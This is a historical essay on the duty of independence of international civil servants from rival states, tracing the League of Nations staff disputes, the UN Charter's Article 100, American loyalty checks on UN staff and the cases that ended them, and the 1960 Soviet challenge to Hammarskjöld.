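# The loyalty of international civil servants from rival states

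## The duty of independence and its origins, 1919–1946

An international civil servant works for an international organisation and answers to it alone in official duties. United Nations staff are the best-known example, but the World Health Organization, the International Labour Organization (ILO) and many smaller bodies employ people on similar terms. These employees form the organisation's secretariat, its permanent staff, which works under an executive head. At the United Nations, this is the Secretary-General. They do the preparatory work for governments' joint decisions and then carry those decisions out. Almost all of them are also nationals of a state, called the home state, which usually has its own interests in the work.

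International civil servants promise when they join not to take instructions from any government, including their own. The promise goes back to the League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War founded in 1919 to keep the peace and the United Nations replaced in 1946. Outsiders have doubted the promise most when the official came from a rival power, such as Germany or Italy in the 1930s, the Soviet Union or the United States in the Cold War, or China more recently. An international body for the safety of artificial intelligence that hired both Americans and Chinese would face the same doubt from the start.

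### What the Charter asks of officials and of states

Article 100 of the Charter of the United Nations (1945), the organisation's founding treaty, binds both the staff and the member states. Staff "shall not seek or receive instructions" from any government or other outside authority, and they must refrain from any action that "might reflect on their position as international officials". Because the ban covers seeking instructions as well as receiving them, an official who asks the foreign ministry at home which wording it would like has broken the rule even if the ministry declines to answer. Each member state undertakes to respect the "exclusively international character" of the staff's responsibilities and "not to seek to influence them" in carrying those out.

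A Secretary-General can censure or dismiss an official who takes orders from home, but Article 100 contains no penalty for the government that gave the orders. Much of the practical protection therefore has to come from other rules about who hires and pays officials, who can end their contracts and who can arrest them.

Under Article 101, the Secretary-General appoints staff according to regulations set by the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. Paragraph 3 makes efficiency, competence and integrity the "paramount consideration" and adds that "due regard" must go to recruiting "on as wide a geographical basis as possible", a requirement known as geographical distribution. The drafters ranked this requirement below competence and meant "geographical" literally. In his lecture *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, Hammarskjöld (1961), the second Secretary-General,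 pointed out that nobody at the founding treated it as a call for political or ideological representation. A Brazilian official, for example, contributes knowledge of Brazil but does not vote on its behalf.

International organisations seek staff from many countries, even though officials are supposed to set their nationality aside. The historian Gram-Skjoldager, in *From the League of Nations to the United Nations*, gives two reasons. Posts confer prestige, and states that hold none are slow to regard the organisation as theirs. Officials from many countries also bring languages, skills and contacts that the work needs. She adds that this closeness to national elites conflicts with undivided loyalty to the organisation. The tension has persisted because both the national ties and the loyalty are useful.

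Article 105 of the UN Charter gives officials such immunities as are "necessary for the independent exercise of their functions". These are meant to stop a state, above all the home state, from prosecuting an official for something done on the organisation's behalf. The *Report of the Preparatory Commission of the United Nations* (1945), produced by the interim body that set up the organisation, contains draft staff regulations that limit this protection. Under them, immunity exists in the interests of the organisation and does not excuse officials from private obligations or police regulations. The Secretary-General alone decides whether to waive it.

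The Commission also drafted the oath. A new official swears to exercise the functions of the post "in all loyalty, discretion, and conscience", to act "with the interests of the United Nations only in view", and neither to seek nor to accept instructions about those duties from any outside authority. The Secretary-General and the most senior deputies were to take the oath aloud before the General Assembly. The wording of such rules has changed little. The Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation's *Between internationalism and integrity* compares a League staff regulation of 1926 with the United Nations regulation of 2018, and both use nearly the same words to declare that officials' responsibilities are international and not national.

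### Independence, impartiality, neutrality, loyalty

People who argue about these articles use independence interchangeably with three other words, but it concerns where an official's orders come from. The United Nations survey of practice under Article 100 in the 1980s records that an official circulated an unofficial early version of a government's proposal to colleagues, without permission and without saying whose it was. The Secretary-General censured the official in writing, on the ground that the official had become an instrument of unauthorised communication between a delegation and the Secretariat. The objection was to the undisclosed channel, whatever the proposal's merits.

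Impartiality concerns how an official treats the parties to a question. An official can be independent and still be partial. For example, she might check one side's maps more sceptically than the other's when writing a background paper on a border dispute, even though no government has tried to influence her. The fullest early definition of impartiality is in the International Civil Service Advisory Board's *Report on Standards of Conduct in the International Civil Service* (1954), a code that the heads of the United Nations agencies had requested. It equates impartiality with objectivity, tolerance and restraint. Under the code, officials do not have the private citizen's freedom to "take sides" in public.

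Neutrality, in its older and stricter sense, means taking no position on a political controversy. Sir Eric Drummond, the League's first Secretary-General, never addressed its Assembly, and he spoke in its Council much as the secretary of a committee would. The older sense fits the United Nations badly, because Articles 98 and 99 of the Charter give its Secretary-General political work. Hammarskjöld came to use "neutrality" to mean freedom from national influence in doing that work.

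Loyalty means a positive commitment to the organisation's purposes. In the Board's example, an official should put every relevant fact before superiors while a decision is still open, including the awkward ones, and may record a contrary view in the files. Once they have decided, the official must carry out the decision and even defend it. This can be hard for a national of the state that lost the vote. The Preparatory Commission held that loyalty to the United Nations is "in no way incompatible" with attachment to one's own country, whose "higher interest" the official serves by serving the organisation. But a government in a crisis may define its higher interest differently. The Board, more candidly, acknowledged that people speak of conflicts between the two loyalties. It required the official to put the organisation first if a conflict arose, and to resign if unable to do so.

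The duty of independence allows officials to keep their national attachments. The draft regulations of 1945 say that staff "are not expected to give up their national sentiments", or their political or religious convictions. Harold Butler of the ILO had gone further in 1932, in a passage that the Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation quotes. He thought a person who had lived mostly abroad was of little use to an international staff, and he dismissed the idea of recruiting "colourless cosmopolitans".

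### Four ways to reach an official

A home state can influence an official without issuing instructions, mainly through the official's appointment, pay and future career, and through threats to the official or their family.

A government that has picked the right person for a post may never need to give that person an order. It can do this by nominating someone, by demanding government clearance (a home state's approval of its national before the organisation hires or keeps that person), or by relying on a reserved post, a senior post that by custom always goes to a national of the same state. Article 101 leaves the choice to the Secretary-General, who still depends on governments for names and background information. Hammarskjöld conceded that the United Nations could not have an investigating agency like those of states, and so had to accept their help in finding out about candidates, while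 keeping the final decision for itself.

A cruder way for a government to influence an official is to supplement a salary or offer a decoration. According to Lee's *The German Attempt to Reform the League* (1977), Max Beer, a German journalist in the League's Information Department, extracted "immense monetary gains" from colleagues in Berlin as well as from the Secretariat, which embarrassed the German Foreign Ministry. The Preparatory Commission barred staff from accepting any honour, decoration, favour, gift or fee for services rendered while in office. It also wanted salaries that compared well with those of the best-paid national services. It gave recruitment as the reason, but a good salary also makes an official harder to tempt with a supplement.

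The official's future career depends largely on the contract. A career appointment is a permanent contract with the organisation, with no expected return to government service. A fixed-term appointment ends on a set date unless the organisation renews it. Secondment is the loan of a government employee to an international organisation for a fixed term, with a post at home to return to. Many other people on fixed terms have never worked for a government. The difference matters because an official on secondment goes back to the ministry whose wishes he may have had to refuse, while a university economist who loses a fixed-term post goes back to the labour market. The Board insisted in 1954 that officials on secondment are international officials like any others during their service and represent no government. That is clear as law, but Hammarskjöld's point was that someone on loan for a year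 or two is in a different psychological position from someone who contemplates no later career with the national government.

Because a Secretary-General learns many governments' secrets, the Preparatory Commission asked member states not to offer one, at least immediately after retirement, any government position in which that knowledge might embarrass other members.

Threats are the last resort and the hardest to guard against. In 1986, during a run of arrests and detentions of staff, the Secretary-General told the General Assembly's budget committee that an official stays independent as long as he knows he will be protected from interference and from "prosecution, loss of freedom or death". On this account, which appears in the United Nations survey, independence depends on the official being safe and responsible only to the Secretary-General, and does not require a permanent contract.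 Article 105 helps protect officials from prosecution if the state concerned respects it, but it does not cover their parents or siblings at home.

### Hankey's nine secretaries and Drummond's staff

Before 1919 hardly anybody had tried to build an independent international staff. The International Telegraph Union (1865), the Universal Postal Union (1874) and the International Health Office (1909) relied on nationals of the host country or officials on secondment. The International Institute of Agriculture had a dedicated international secretariat from 1905, but it hired only people whose governments had approved them.

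The first plan for the League followed this pattern. Sir Maurice Hankey, the British official to whom the Allied Powers had offered the post of Secretary-General, proposed nine national secretaries, each with a staff from his own country. They would take turns as secretary to the League's Council, its small executive body, under the Secretary-General's supervision. Everybody would have known which country each secretary served, and no state would have had to trust a rival's national with its business. But the League would have had nine separate national offices and nobody whose job was to consider the League as a whole.

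Drummond, a senior British diplomat, became Secretary-General in Hankey's place and scrapped the idea. He was free to do so because the Covenant, the League's founding document, provided for little more than a Secretary-General and "such secretaries and staff as may be required". Working from a small office in London with a staff of three, Drummond organised the Secretariat into sections, each covering one field of policy and staffed by officials of several nationalities. These officials would be, in his phrase, "solely the servants of the League".

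Arthur Balfour, the British member of the League Council, gave the principle its classic statement in a report to the Council. He wrote that people who joined the Secretariat stopped serving their own countries and, "for the time being", served the League alone. The same paragraph said that no nation or group of nations ought to have a monopoly in supplying the staff, so geographical spread and international responsibility entered the tradition together. The phrase "for the time being" allowed officials to go home afterwards, and this caused much of the later trouble.

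The first staff regulations, of 1922, formalised the principle by making officials responsible to the Secretary-General alone. They needed his consent to hold political office or a second job, or to publish or lecture on League affairs, and they could not accept honours while they served. Governments had already begun to test the arrangement. The Council could refuse appointments but seldom did. At the Assembly of 1920, however, the South African delegate, Sir Reginald Blankenberg, proposed that Drummond share every new appointment with two members of the Council, which Drummond successfully resisted. Gram-Skjoldager counts 15 nationalities in the Secretariat in 1920 and 43 in 1938, as the share of member states with a national on its staff rose from 36 to 62 per cent.

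### The Committee of Thirteen

The top of the Secretariat never closely matched Drummond's theory. Britain and France divided the two highest posts between them by unwritten agreement, and after Germany joined the League in 1926, the three posts of Under-Secretary-General were in effect reserved for Germany, Italy and Japan. The Under-Secretaries-General formally ran sections of the Secretariat, but Lee found in the German archives that they served more as liaison with their home governments, while the directors beneath them did the administrative work.

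Lee's account of how Berlin filled its share of League posts is the best evidence here of a home state using appointments to exert influence. An early German estimate put the country's due at 41 to 59 positions, but Drummond reduced this to ten. The highest went to Albert Dufour-Feronce. The Foreign Ministry thought him an agreeable talker without much analytical power, so it also sent a clever young assistant, Werner von Schmieden, whom the state secretary described as Dufour's "corset-stay". Nearly all the Germans had the ministry's confidence, and with several exceptions they came from it or another German ministry. The ministry had great hopes that they could change League policy from the inside.

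By 1929 those hopes had soured, and Berlin blamed Anglo-French domination. That September the Assembly adopted a British resolution setting up a committee of inquiry into the Secretariat, which became known as the Committee of Thirteen for its size. The majority recommended long-term contracts, a pension system and more Under-Secretaries-General. Two members, Count Johann von Bernstorff for Germany and Gallavresi for Italy, dissented on virtually every point. They opposed long-term contracts for everyone except translators and technicians, and wanted to abolish the post of Deputy Secretary-General. They also argued for what they called the collegial principle, under which five Under-Secretaries-General would divide the sections of the Secretariat among themselves and take a larger part in running it.

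Accounts differ a little on how far the minority wished to go. *The League Secretariat*, a notice in The Spectator in July 1930, accused the minority report of seeking to destroy the whole principle of the international civil service by replacing it with national delegates seconded to Geneva. The Spectator opposed the proposal, but the short contracts that Lee describes would have had much the same effect, since people without tenure in Geneva would mostly have come from a ministry and gone back to one.

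The Italian government made a plausible public case against permanent tenure. *League of Nations*, a New Zealand newspaper item of August 1930, relays it from the Manchester Guardian's correspondent in Geneva. Italy argued that the specialists the League needed would not want to spend their lives in an international bureaucracy. It also argued that good officials did not fear for the renewal of their contracts, whereas permanent tenure risked creating "a mediocre official incapable of elimination". Both arguments reflected Italy's complaint of "Anglo-French Hegemony", that an independent Secretariat suited the powers that already led it.

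The complaint was weak on numbers. In February 1930 Ernst von Weizsäcker, who ran the League section of the German Foreign Ministry, told his colleagues that Britain and Italy each had eleven officials, that Germany and France each had nine, and that Germany had people in every important section. Lee checked the League's confidential staff lists and found that the French contingent never outnumbered the German one between 1927 and 1930. The complaint was stronger on rank, because the Secretary-General was British and the Deputy was French. However, the minority's remedy would have extended this privilege to the other great powers rather than abolishing it. Germany had hoped to win over the smaller states with talk of breaking the Anglo-French bloc, but those states voted with the majority.

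League officials who had undertaken to act only in the League's interests helped draft their home states' case against the principle of an international staff. In April and May 1930, Dufour-Feronce, an Under-Secretary-General of the League, worked out the Italo-German position with his Italian colleague Paulucci, and it became the basis of the minority report. Schmieden, another serving official, helped with a preliminary plan for it. A year earlier, Dufour-Feronce and Beer had written Germany's reply to Drummond's reform proposals. The officials' part in this work is strong evidence that the principle needed more protection.

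The majority won on contracts, and ordinary officials gained security of tenure. In September 1930 the German foreign minister, Julius Curtius, agreed with his British counterpart, Arthur Henderson, that Germany would accept long-term contracts and pensions and that the question of the highest posts would go back to the committee. There, governments bargained over the posts. Under a deal reached in October 1932, the Frenchman Joseph Avenol was to succeed Drummond, a German was to direct the Economic and Financial Sections, and no state was to have more than two high officials at once. The last rule forced out Pierre Comert, the French director of the Information Department, as Berlin had wanted.

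### Officials who answered to Berlin and Rome

According to Gram-Skjoldager, German and Italian staff began to take directions from their foreign ministries in the late 1920s and early 1930s, and to leak information from the Secretariat to Berlin and Rome. The League responded by introducing an oath. In 1930 the Assembly's budget committee accepted the Committee of Thirteen's chapter on staff obligations, on the understanding that every new official would sign a declaration of loyalty. New officials made this declaration from 1932, in words that the United Nations oath repeats almost exactly.

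Hammarskjöld in 1961 blamed the damage on "German and Italian Fascists", and this has become the usual account. It is fair for Italy, which had been under Mussolini since 1922, but it fits Germany less well because Hitler took power only in January 1933. Both the conduct that Gram-Skjoldager describes and the drafting that Lee documents had begun under the Weimar Republic, a parliamentary state whose League policy was constructive for at least part of the time. Dictatorship made matters worse, but a democratic government with a grievance had already found it natural to use its nationals in Geneva as its own people.

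The worst breach was committed by Avenol, the League's Secretary-General. In the summer of 1940, after the German invasion of France, he declared that the League's only viable course was to "work hand in hand with Hitler" for the unity of Europe, which would involve expelling every British member of the staff. This was a failure of loyalty, whereas the 1922 regulations were written mainly to protect independence. A rule against taking instructions is of little use when an executive head reaches such a view unprompted.

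The officials' immunity also proved inadequate during the war, because the League's agreement on their diplomatic status bound only Switzerland. That agreement, provisional from 1921 and formal from 1926, gave senior officials the same status as heads of diplomatic missions. When League officials tried to leave wartime Europe, France and Spain did not always respect their status. The United Nations addressed this in 1946 with a convention on privileges and immunities open to all its members, 162 of which had signed by the time of Gram-Skjoldager's account.

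### San Francisco and London, 1945

The governments that met at San Francisco in 1945 to write the UN Charter judged that the League's experiment had worked. The Soviet Union joined China, the United Kingdom and the United States in proposing the text that became Article 100, and the conference accepted it unanimously. The article put the ban on instructions, previously in staff regulations, into a treaty. It also added an undertaking by states not to influence the staff, which the Covenant had lacked. The conference rejected a plan for member states to elect deputies in the same way as the Secretary-General. Opponents feared that the deputies would answer to the bodies that elected them, a risk the League's Under-Secretaries-General had already shown.

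The Preparatory Commission, which met in London from 24 November 1945 and finished its report on 23 December, worked out the details. One delegation proposed that every appointment should need the consent of the candidate's home state. As Hammarskjöld reports it, the delegation argued that the Secretariat could not work without the confidence of governments, that governments would have confidence in people they had approved, and that those people would be exclusively international once in post. The great majority of states rejected the proposal. They thought it extremely undesirable for the regulations to give governments any particular rights over appointments, because such rights would indirectly expose the Secretary-General to political pressure.

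The two sides disagreed about what a veto over appointments would do. The sponsor saw consent as a requirement that an official met once, on appointment. The majority saw that a Secretary-General who needs a government's agreement to the next appointment has a reason to keep that government satisfied with the officials already appointed. The sponsor's position still had some merit, because a secretariat full of people whom their own governments regard as traitors or exiles will find some governments unwilling to deal with it. The Commission itself wrote that the Secretariat could not do its work without the confidence of all the members, but it expected the staff to earn that confidence through their conduct and refused to secure it by giving governments a power of approval.

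On contracts the Commission sided with the 1930 majority and made a better case than anyone had made then. It argued that many of the best candidates would stay away without some prospect of a career. It also said that officials could not be expected "fully to subordinate the special interests of their countries" if they were "merely detached temporarily from national administrations" and depended on them for their future. Most of the staff should therefore make their careers in the Secretariat, on indefinite contracts reviewed every five years. The reviews partly answered the Italian concern that nobody could remove mediocre officials. The Commission added that no one should lose a post to make way for a person of another nationality, a rule that would have kept Comert in his post.

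The Secretary-General could give temporary posts to technical specialists, to people with political qualifications for an urgent task, and to nationals of regions with too few staff if no suitable permanent candidate was ready. Officials of national services could come on secondment for up to two years, so that people in the Secretariat and in national governments would know each other better. Anyone appointed for two years or more had to resign from any other employment, public or private, so only officials on shorter appointments could keep their posts at home.

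The scheme was weakest for senior officials, who were likely to face the most pressure. Assistant Secretaries-General, directors and other principal officers were to have renewable contracts of at most five years. Governments had haggled over such posts in 1932, and their holders would have the most reason to think about their next job. The career principle also lacked the Charter's authority, since neither Article 100 nor Article 101 specifies how long a contract should last. The UN General Assembly (1946) included the Commission's opening recommendation on recruitment in its resolution 13 (I) that February, but the passage about officials on loan was in an explanatory report, which the Commission asked the Assembly to pass to the Secretary-General "for his guidance". A government could lend its nationals and call them home again without breaking any article of the Charter, and the Soviet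 Union, which had co-sponsored Article 100, made that its regular practice.

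## American loyalty investigations of United Nations staff, 1949–1986

The first large challenge to Article 100 came from the United States, which had co-sponsored it and hosted the United Nations headquarters in New York. At the founding, American delegates had argued that the Secretary-General should have a free hand in choosing staff. For some years afterwards, the State Department neither recommended nor cleared Americans for jobs in the Secretariat. In a secret *Circular airgram* (1953), Matthews, the Acting Secretary of State, explained to 62 diplomatic posts how that policy had changed. In the autumn of 1949, the Department had begun to worry that American communists were entering the Secretariat. Under a secret arrangement with Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, it gave him adverse comments on some of his American staff and a number of applicants.

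Accounts differ on who proposed the arrangement. Matthews presented it as the Department's idea. According to the National Archives' *Classification 138*, a guide to the files of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), Lie himself asked for such clearances as early as 1949, over the objections of the Soviet Union, Canada and groups of UN employees. The Department's historians found no record of the arrangement in its files, and its own officials were trying to establish the origins later in 1953.

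Because of rules on classified information, the Department could give Lie only very brief summaries of its comments. Lie also believed he had no authority to dismiss anyone for being a communist, so when he did end such a person's employment, he had to rely on some other power in the staff regulations. An official who lost a post this way might never learn the real reason and so be unable to respond to it.

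### The inquiries of 1952

The arrangement stayed secret, but the suspicions behind it became public in 1952. That summer a federal grand jury in New York, a citizens' panel that decides whether to bring criminal charges, began to investigate communist infiltration of the Secretariat. It indicted nobody but issued a formal statement criticising both the United Nations and the State Department. Judiciary subcommittees in Congress, including the Senate's, held hearings on the same subject. Several UN employees invoked their Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination and refused to answer questions about Communist Party membership and espionage. Lie suspended a number of Americans or put them on leave, then dismissed them.

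A refusal to answer was poor evidence of disloyalty. The hostile American pamphlet *U.N. Judgment Day* called it "presumptive evidence", but a witness who had never spied for anyone might have had a past membership to hide or friends to protect. In 1961 Hammarskjöld judged that the charges had concerned a small number of people and had rested largely on inference rather than on direct evidence or admissions. The investigators also asked about the witnesses' loyalty to the United States, which had little to do with the UN oath. Testing compliance with Article 100 would have meant asking whether they had taken instructions about their work from outside the organisation.

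Lie asked three lawyers what the Charter allowed him to do. They were William Mitchell, Attorney General under President Hoover; Sir Edwin Herbert, who had run British censorship during the war; and a Belgian professor of international law. The preamble to the Truman Library's *Executive Order 10422* sets out their main conclusions. The Secretary-General should not hire or keep an American if he had reasonable grounds to believe that the person had been, was, or was "likely to be" involved in spying or subversion against the United States. The American government should give him the information he needed to decide, and all member states should recognise that the choice of staff was his alone.

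Lie declared that he would base his personnel policy on this advice, which went far beyond his earlier view of his powers. The words "likely to be" allowed him to dismiss people for things they had not done. In *Le secrétariat des Nations Unies*, a 1953 article for the French newspaper Combat, Henri Laugier complained that the jurists had given Lie rights that went beyond the Charter and the staff regulations. He also criticised Lie for letting the American government extend its methods of inquiry to UN staff on UN premises.

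Many governments disliked the advice too. Matthews listed India, Canada, the Netherlands, Egypt, Belgium, Sweden, Mexico and France among those with reservations. Some delegates told the Americans privately that it would leave officials so dependent on their own governments that nobody could recruit an independent staff. Most states had rejected a rule of government consent in 1945 for similar reasons. Matthews expected a majority to support the jurists only if they became convinced that American support for the United Nations depended on it.

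### Executive Order 10422

Secretary of State Acheson's *Memorandum of Conversation with the President* (1952) records that on 11 December 1952 President Truman agreed that the government should do its best to meet the jurists' proposal. Truman signed Executive Order 10422 on 9 January 1953. It covered every American the United Nations employed or was considering for a job, from senior officials to clerks, and other organisations could join by arrangement.

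The Secretary-General started the process by sending the Secretary of State the person's name and personal details. The Civil Service Commission, which ran federal employment, then searched the files of the FBI, military intelligence, congressional committees and local police, and contacted schools, former employers and references. The FBI carried out a full field investigation of all internationally recruited staff, and of other staff if the Commission found anything damaging.

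A loyalty board next considered whether, "on all the evidence", there was "a reasonable doubt as to the loyalty" of the person to the American government. Unlike in a criminal trial, a doubt therefore counted against the official. The board could take account of sabotage, espionage, treason, the advocacy of revolution, leaks of government information, or past service to another government's interests while employed by the American government. It could also consider membership of, or "sympathetic association" with, any organisation that the Attorney General had designated as communist, fascist, totalitarian or subversive. The order did not require the board to consider how the person had behaved at the United Nations.

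At first, the boards that judged federal employees also heard these cases. In June 1953, an amendment created a separate International Organizations Employees Loyalty Board of at least three members, all government employees. The amended *Executive Order 10422* (Office of the Federal Register, 1953) gave the accused a written statement of the allegations, a right to reply, and a hearing with a lawyer and witnesses. The accused could also cross-examine anyone who testified against them. However, the statement had to be only as detailed as security permitted, and the board could rely on confidential information the accused never saw.

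The Secretary-General received the board's conclusion as an advisory opinion, with reasons as full as security allowed. If an investigation found nothing damaging, the Secretary of State told him so. The Secretary-General might also receive damaging information during an investigation, so that he could decide whether to act before it ended.

How much the Secretary-General would learn depended on the board. Franklin, a State Department security official, recorded its early intentions in *Transmission of Information under Executive Orders 10422 and 10459*, a note of a meeting with the board on 5 August 1953. When the board found against someone, it would send a summary of the damaging information. When favourable evidence outweighed damaging evidence, it would send only a clearance. It also agreed to withhold the names of any federal employees with whom a suspect had associated. This protected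 people who were not under investigation, but the Secretary-General could read that an official had suspicious friends in the American government and be unable to find out who they were.

The board intended to pass on unfinished findings more readily about applicants than about serving staff. It would seldom do so for an employee, because the Secretary-General might have to defend the dismissal before a court. George Ingram, who spoke for the State Department at the meeting, pointed out that the Secretary-General might respond to such findings about an applicant by choosing somebody else, and the investigation could then stop. An applicant could lose a job over an allegation that a hearing would have disproved, and any later clearance would come too late to help.

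Some officials and organisations resisted. Ingram knew of four people who had refused to fill in the form, and the Department was arranging to have them investigated anyway. The National Archives guide records that the International Monetary Fund and the World Health Organization (WHO) would not let the FBI interview their employees or see their files, although the WHO did agree to the checks themselves.

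### The dismissed staff go to the tribunal

The staff Lie had already dismissed appealed to the United Nations Administrative Tribunal, a court inside the international system that hears staff complaints against their organisation. Nine of the Americans argued their cases in public in July 1953, and eleven more were appealing, according to a newspaper report of the time, *Appeals By American Employees*. Counsel for four of them called them "simple and devoted servants of the United Nations" and asked for their old posts back, lost pay and damages.

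The State Department was already looking for a way round the tribunal. At the August meeting Ingram said that tribunals had in the past ruled against dismissals unless the person received a lump sum to settle the contract. He then told the board that, since the jurists' report, the Secretary-General could remove disloyal Americans without being bound by a tribunal's decision. His claim relied heavily on the opinion of three lawyers whom Lie himself had engaged. Later that summer the tribunal ruled in favour of eleven of the dismissed Americans who had invoked the Fifth Amendment. In 1954 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on the effect of the tribunal's awards. The investigations also led to further cases at UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, including that of an official named Duberg.

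### Dismissal on evidence the Secretary-General cannot see

The American case was stronger than the conduct of the inquiries suggests. Matthews described the people who worried the Department as communists or Americans "subject to Communist discipline". Article 100 covers parties as well as governments, so an official who followed a party's orders would have broken the UN's own rule, and espionage would have broken it even more plainly. The United Nations had no investigators who could discover either, while the American government had the files. Washington could not open them completely without exposing its informants and methods, and it left the final decision to the Secretary-General.

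Matthews wrote that if the General Assembly prevented the removal of subversive Americans, Congress would inevitably withhold money or make it illegal to take a UN job without clearance. A senator had already introduced a bill with criminal penalties. An advisory system could reasonably have seemed the mildest option available, both to Washington and to a Secretary-General who needed American funds. But his need for those funds and the threat of legislation also made it harder for him to treat the advice as optional.

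The American board formally had to decide whether there was reasonable doubt about a person's loyalty, while the Secretary-General had to decide whether there were reasonable grounds to believe that the person was engaged in subversion or likely to be. Matthews hoped that the information the United States supplied would persuade the Secretary-General in each case, and added that the difference between the tests would help convince other states that Washington was not trying to destroy the Secretary-General's independence. The Department plainly valued the separate test partly for how it looked, but the difference was real and gave a Secretary-General who wanted to refuse a ground for doing so.

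The State Department had asked Lie to postpone all new appointments of Americans until the order was fully in effect. In his formal reply, he welcomed the offer of information but did not mention this request.

Hammarskjöld gave the fullest answer to the American case in his 1961 lecture. He accepted that officials and governments should trust one another, and that a government might pass on information about a person's suitability, including political activity inconsistent with the duties of an international civil servant. But he objected to dismissing someone on a government's "mere suspicion", or on a conclusion drawn from evidence it would not show the Secretary-General. He argued that this would amount to receiving instructions from that government.

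The argument depends on who makes the decision. If a government supplies a document showing that an official sold Secretariat papers, the Secretary-General can check it, hear the official's explanation and reach his own view. But if the government says only that the official is disloyal, the Secretary-General has nothing to assess. If he agrees, he is carrying out the government's judgment, even if the government calls its message advice and is right about the person.

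Under Hammarskjöld's principle, a real spy would keep the post if a government knew of the spying but could not prove it without losing its source. He did not discuss that case in the lecture, though a Secretary-General could presumably still limit the person's access to sensitive work. Accepting secret evidence would do more harm in a secretariat of rival states, because every government could then remove its own nationals by declaring that the evidence was secret.

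Hammarskjöld said that the United States had recognised the principle in its procedures for hearings and for sending information. The order partly supports his claim, since it provided for reasons and a hearing and left the final decision to the United Nations. But it also let the board limit the reasons as far as it thought security required, so the board decided in each case whether Hammarskjöld received evidence or only a conclusion.

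The principle also gave little protection to people who had not yet been hired. An official told a congressional committee, in testimony quoted in a later court judgment, that as of 1963 only one person had been dismissed on loyalty grounds, but that "in many instances" organisations had decided not to select someone for that reason. The United Nations did not put Americans on its payroll until their investigations were complete. Rejected applicants had no contract to defend and might not know why they had been rejected, so most of the programme's effect was probably on people whose cases no tribunal reviewed.

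The investigations found very few people with communist affiliations, according to the National Archives guide. In 1975 the FBI said that the main subversive problem at the United Nations was Russian nationals, not Americans. These results cannot show how many spies, or people with merely unpopular opinions, the checks deterred from applying. They suggest that the danger Congress and the State Department had described in 1952 was much too small to warrant the large programme they built to meet it.

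### Ozonoff and Hinton

Successive presidents amended the order but kept it. From 1958 the Civil Service Commission took over most of the routine investigation from the FBI. Later changes limited the check on some short-term applicants to State Department files. They also narrowed the clause on associations to groups that use or advocate unlawful force, and removed its mention of sympathy. Two Americans who wanted technical jobs abroad ended the programme by challenging it in court.

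In 1970 the WHO wanted to appoint David Ozonoff, a doctor and expert in health planning, for six months to write a monograph. The FBI investigated his background, the State Department made inquiries overseas, and the government cleared him several months later. When he wanted to work for the WHO again, he learned that he would need a new clearance, and he sued. In *Ozonoff v. Berzak* (1984), Judge Breyer, writing for a federal appeals court, found that the order requiring these clearances violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech.

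Breyer concentrated on the clauses about advocating sedition or revolution. The Supreme Court had held that a government may punish advocacy of force only when it is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. It had also held that a government may not make people give up protected speech to keep a job, and that rules affecting speech must be precise. The order met none of these requirements. A careful applicant would avoid a good deal of lawful political argument as well as incitement, perhaps including support for peaceful but far-reaching constitutional change.

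The government replied that the order only listed factors that a board "may" consider, and that the WHO could still hire whomever it liked. Breyer disagreed, because an applicant would reasonably expect an adverse report to end his chances. He also saw little connection between the job and foreign policy, since Ozonoff was a doctor who wanted to fight disease and would not represent the United States. He did not decide whether a president could issue such an order, and he limited the ruling to WHO applicants.

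William Hinton was a Pennsylvania farmer who had written several books on China. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) hired him as a consultant on a grasslands project in Inner Mongolia in 1980, 1981 and 1982, with a new American loyalty clearance each time. In 1983 he had not received clearance, and the FAO told him that it could not complete his appointment without it. He returned to the same project as an employee of the Chinese government.

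On 8 April 1986 Judge Troutman, of the federal district court in eastern Pennsylvania, ruled in *Hinton v. Devine* (1986) that the whole order was unconstitutionally vague and overbroad. It defined neither "loyalty" nor "derogatory information". He thought a clause about officials who had served another government's interests could apply to a diplomat who had merely lost a policy argument. He also ruled that the secrecy denied Hinton due process, because the government could send damaging information to an employer before the person heard of it, which made the later right to a hearing "a sham at the outset". Even after his clearance in 1984, Hinton could not find out whether his file contained anything damaging or who had received it.

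The government's lawyers in the case described all Americans in international organisations as "de facto" representatives of their country. They said that without the checks, an organisation might put the wrong American on a balanced team and assume that it was "fairly representing the interests of the United States". Troutman took this as a sign that the government wanted to exclude people whose politics it disapproved of. The argument also conflicted with Article 100 of the Charter, under which officials do not represent their home states.

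Both judges, however, protected Ozonoff and Hinton as American citizens with rights against their own government, and neither based the decision on Article 100 of the UN Charter. Regardless of the Charter, officials from a country without independent courts, or without a similar right to political speech, could not have won such a case at home.

### The rules that remain in 2026

Troutman's court barred the government from advising any international organisation about the loyalty of Hinton "or any other United States citizen", as Roy (1986) reported in *U.S. Loyalty Program for Certain UN Employees Declared Unconstitutional*. The government appealed and then moved to drop the appeal, but it left the executive order in place. The Office of the Federal Register's text lists amendments up to 1978 and no revocation. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) contained the loyalty board's rules 26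 years after the judgment, and an unofficial copy of the code's *Operations of the International Organizations Employees Loyalty Board* still listed them in September 2026.

Whether anyone applies these rules is much less certain. PolicyRisk (2026), a website that tracks regulations, describes the board as "nominally operative". According to the National Archives guide, Americans at the UN "now" undergo a search of government files, followed by a full investigation if needed, but the page is undated and may describe practice before 1986. The rules could remain in the code even if the board no longer meets or no longer sends the opinions that the Hinton injunction forbade.

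A separate statute, the U.S. Code's *Loyalty check on United States personnel*, requires a loyalty and security investigation of anyone who is to serve as a representative, delegate or alternate of the United States. This does not conflict with Article 100, because delegates, unlike international civil servants, are supposed to take instructions from their government.

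## Khrushchev and Hammarskjöld on whether an official can be neutral, 1960–1961

American investigators had asked whether particular officials were loyal. In the autumn of 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, went further and claimed that no official from any country could be impartial between the Cold War blocs. If he was right, no official could keep the oath of independence, and the blocs might as well openly divide the leadership of the Secretariat among themselves. Hammarskjöld gave his full answer in Oxford in May 1961.

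### The Soviet case after the Congo

The quarrel began over the Congo, which became independent of Belgium in the summer of 1960. Belgian troops moved in within days, and Patrice Lumumba's government asked the United Nations for military help. The Security Council authorised Hammarskjöld to provide it. The province of Katanga seceded, and the central government split into rival factions, each with foreign backers.

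On 23 September Khrushchev told the General Assembly that the troops sent to assist Lumumba had instead occupied the airfields, taken over the radio station and paralysed the lawful government. According to the United Nations record, he proposed to abolish the post of Secretary-General and replace it with three people, one each to represent the states in Western military alliances, the socialist states and the neutralist states.

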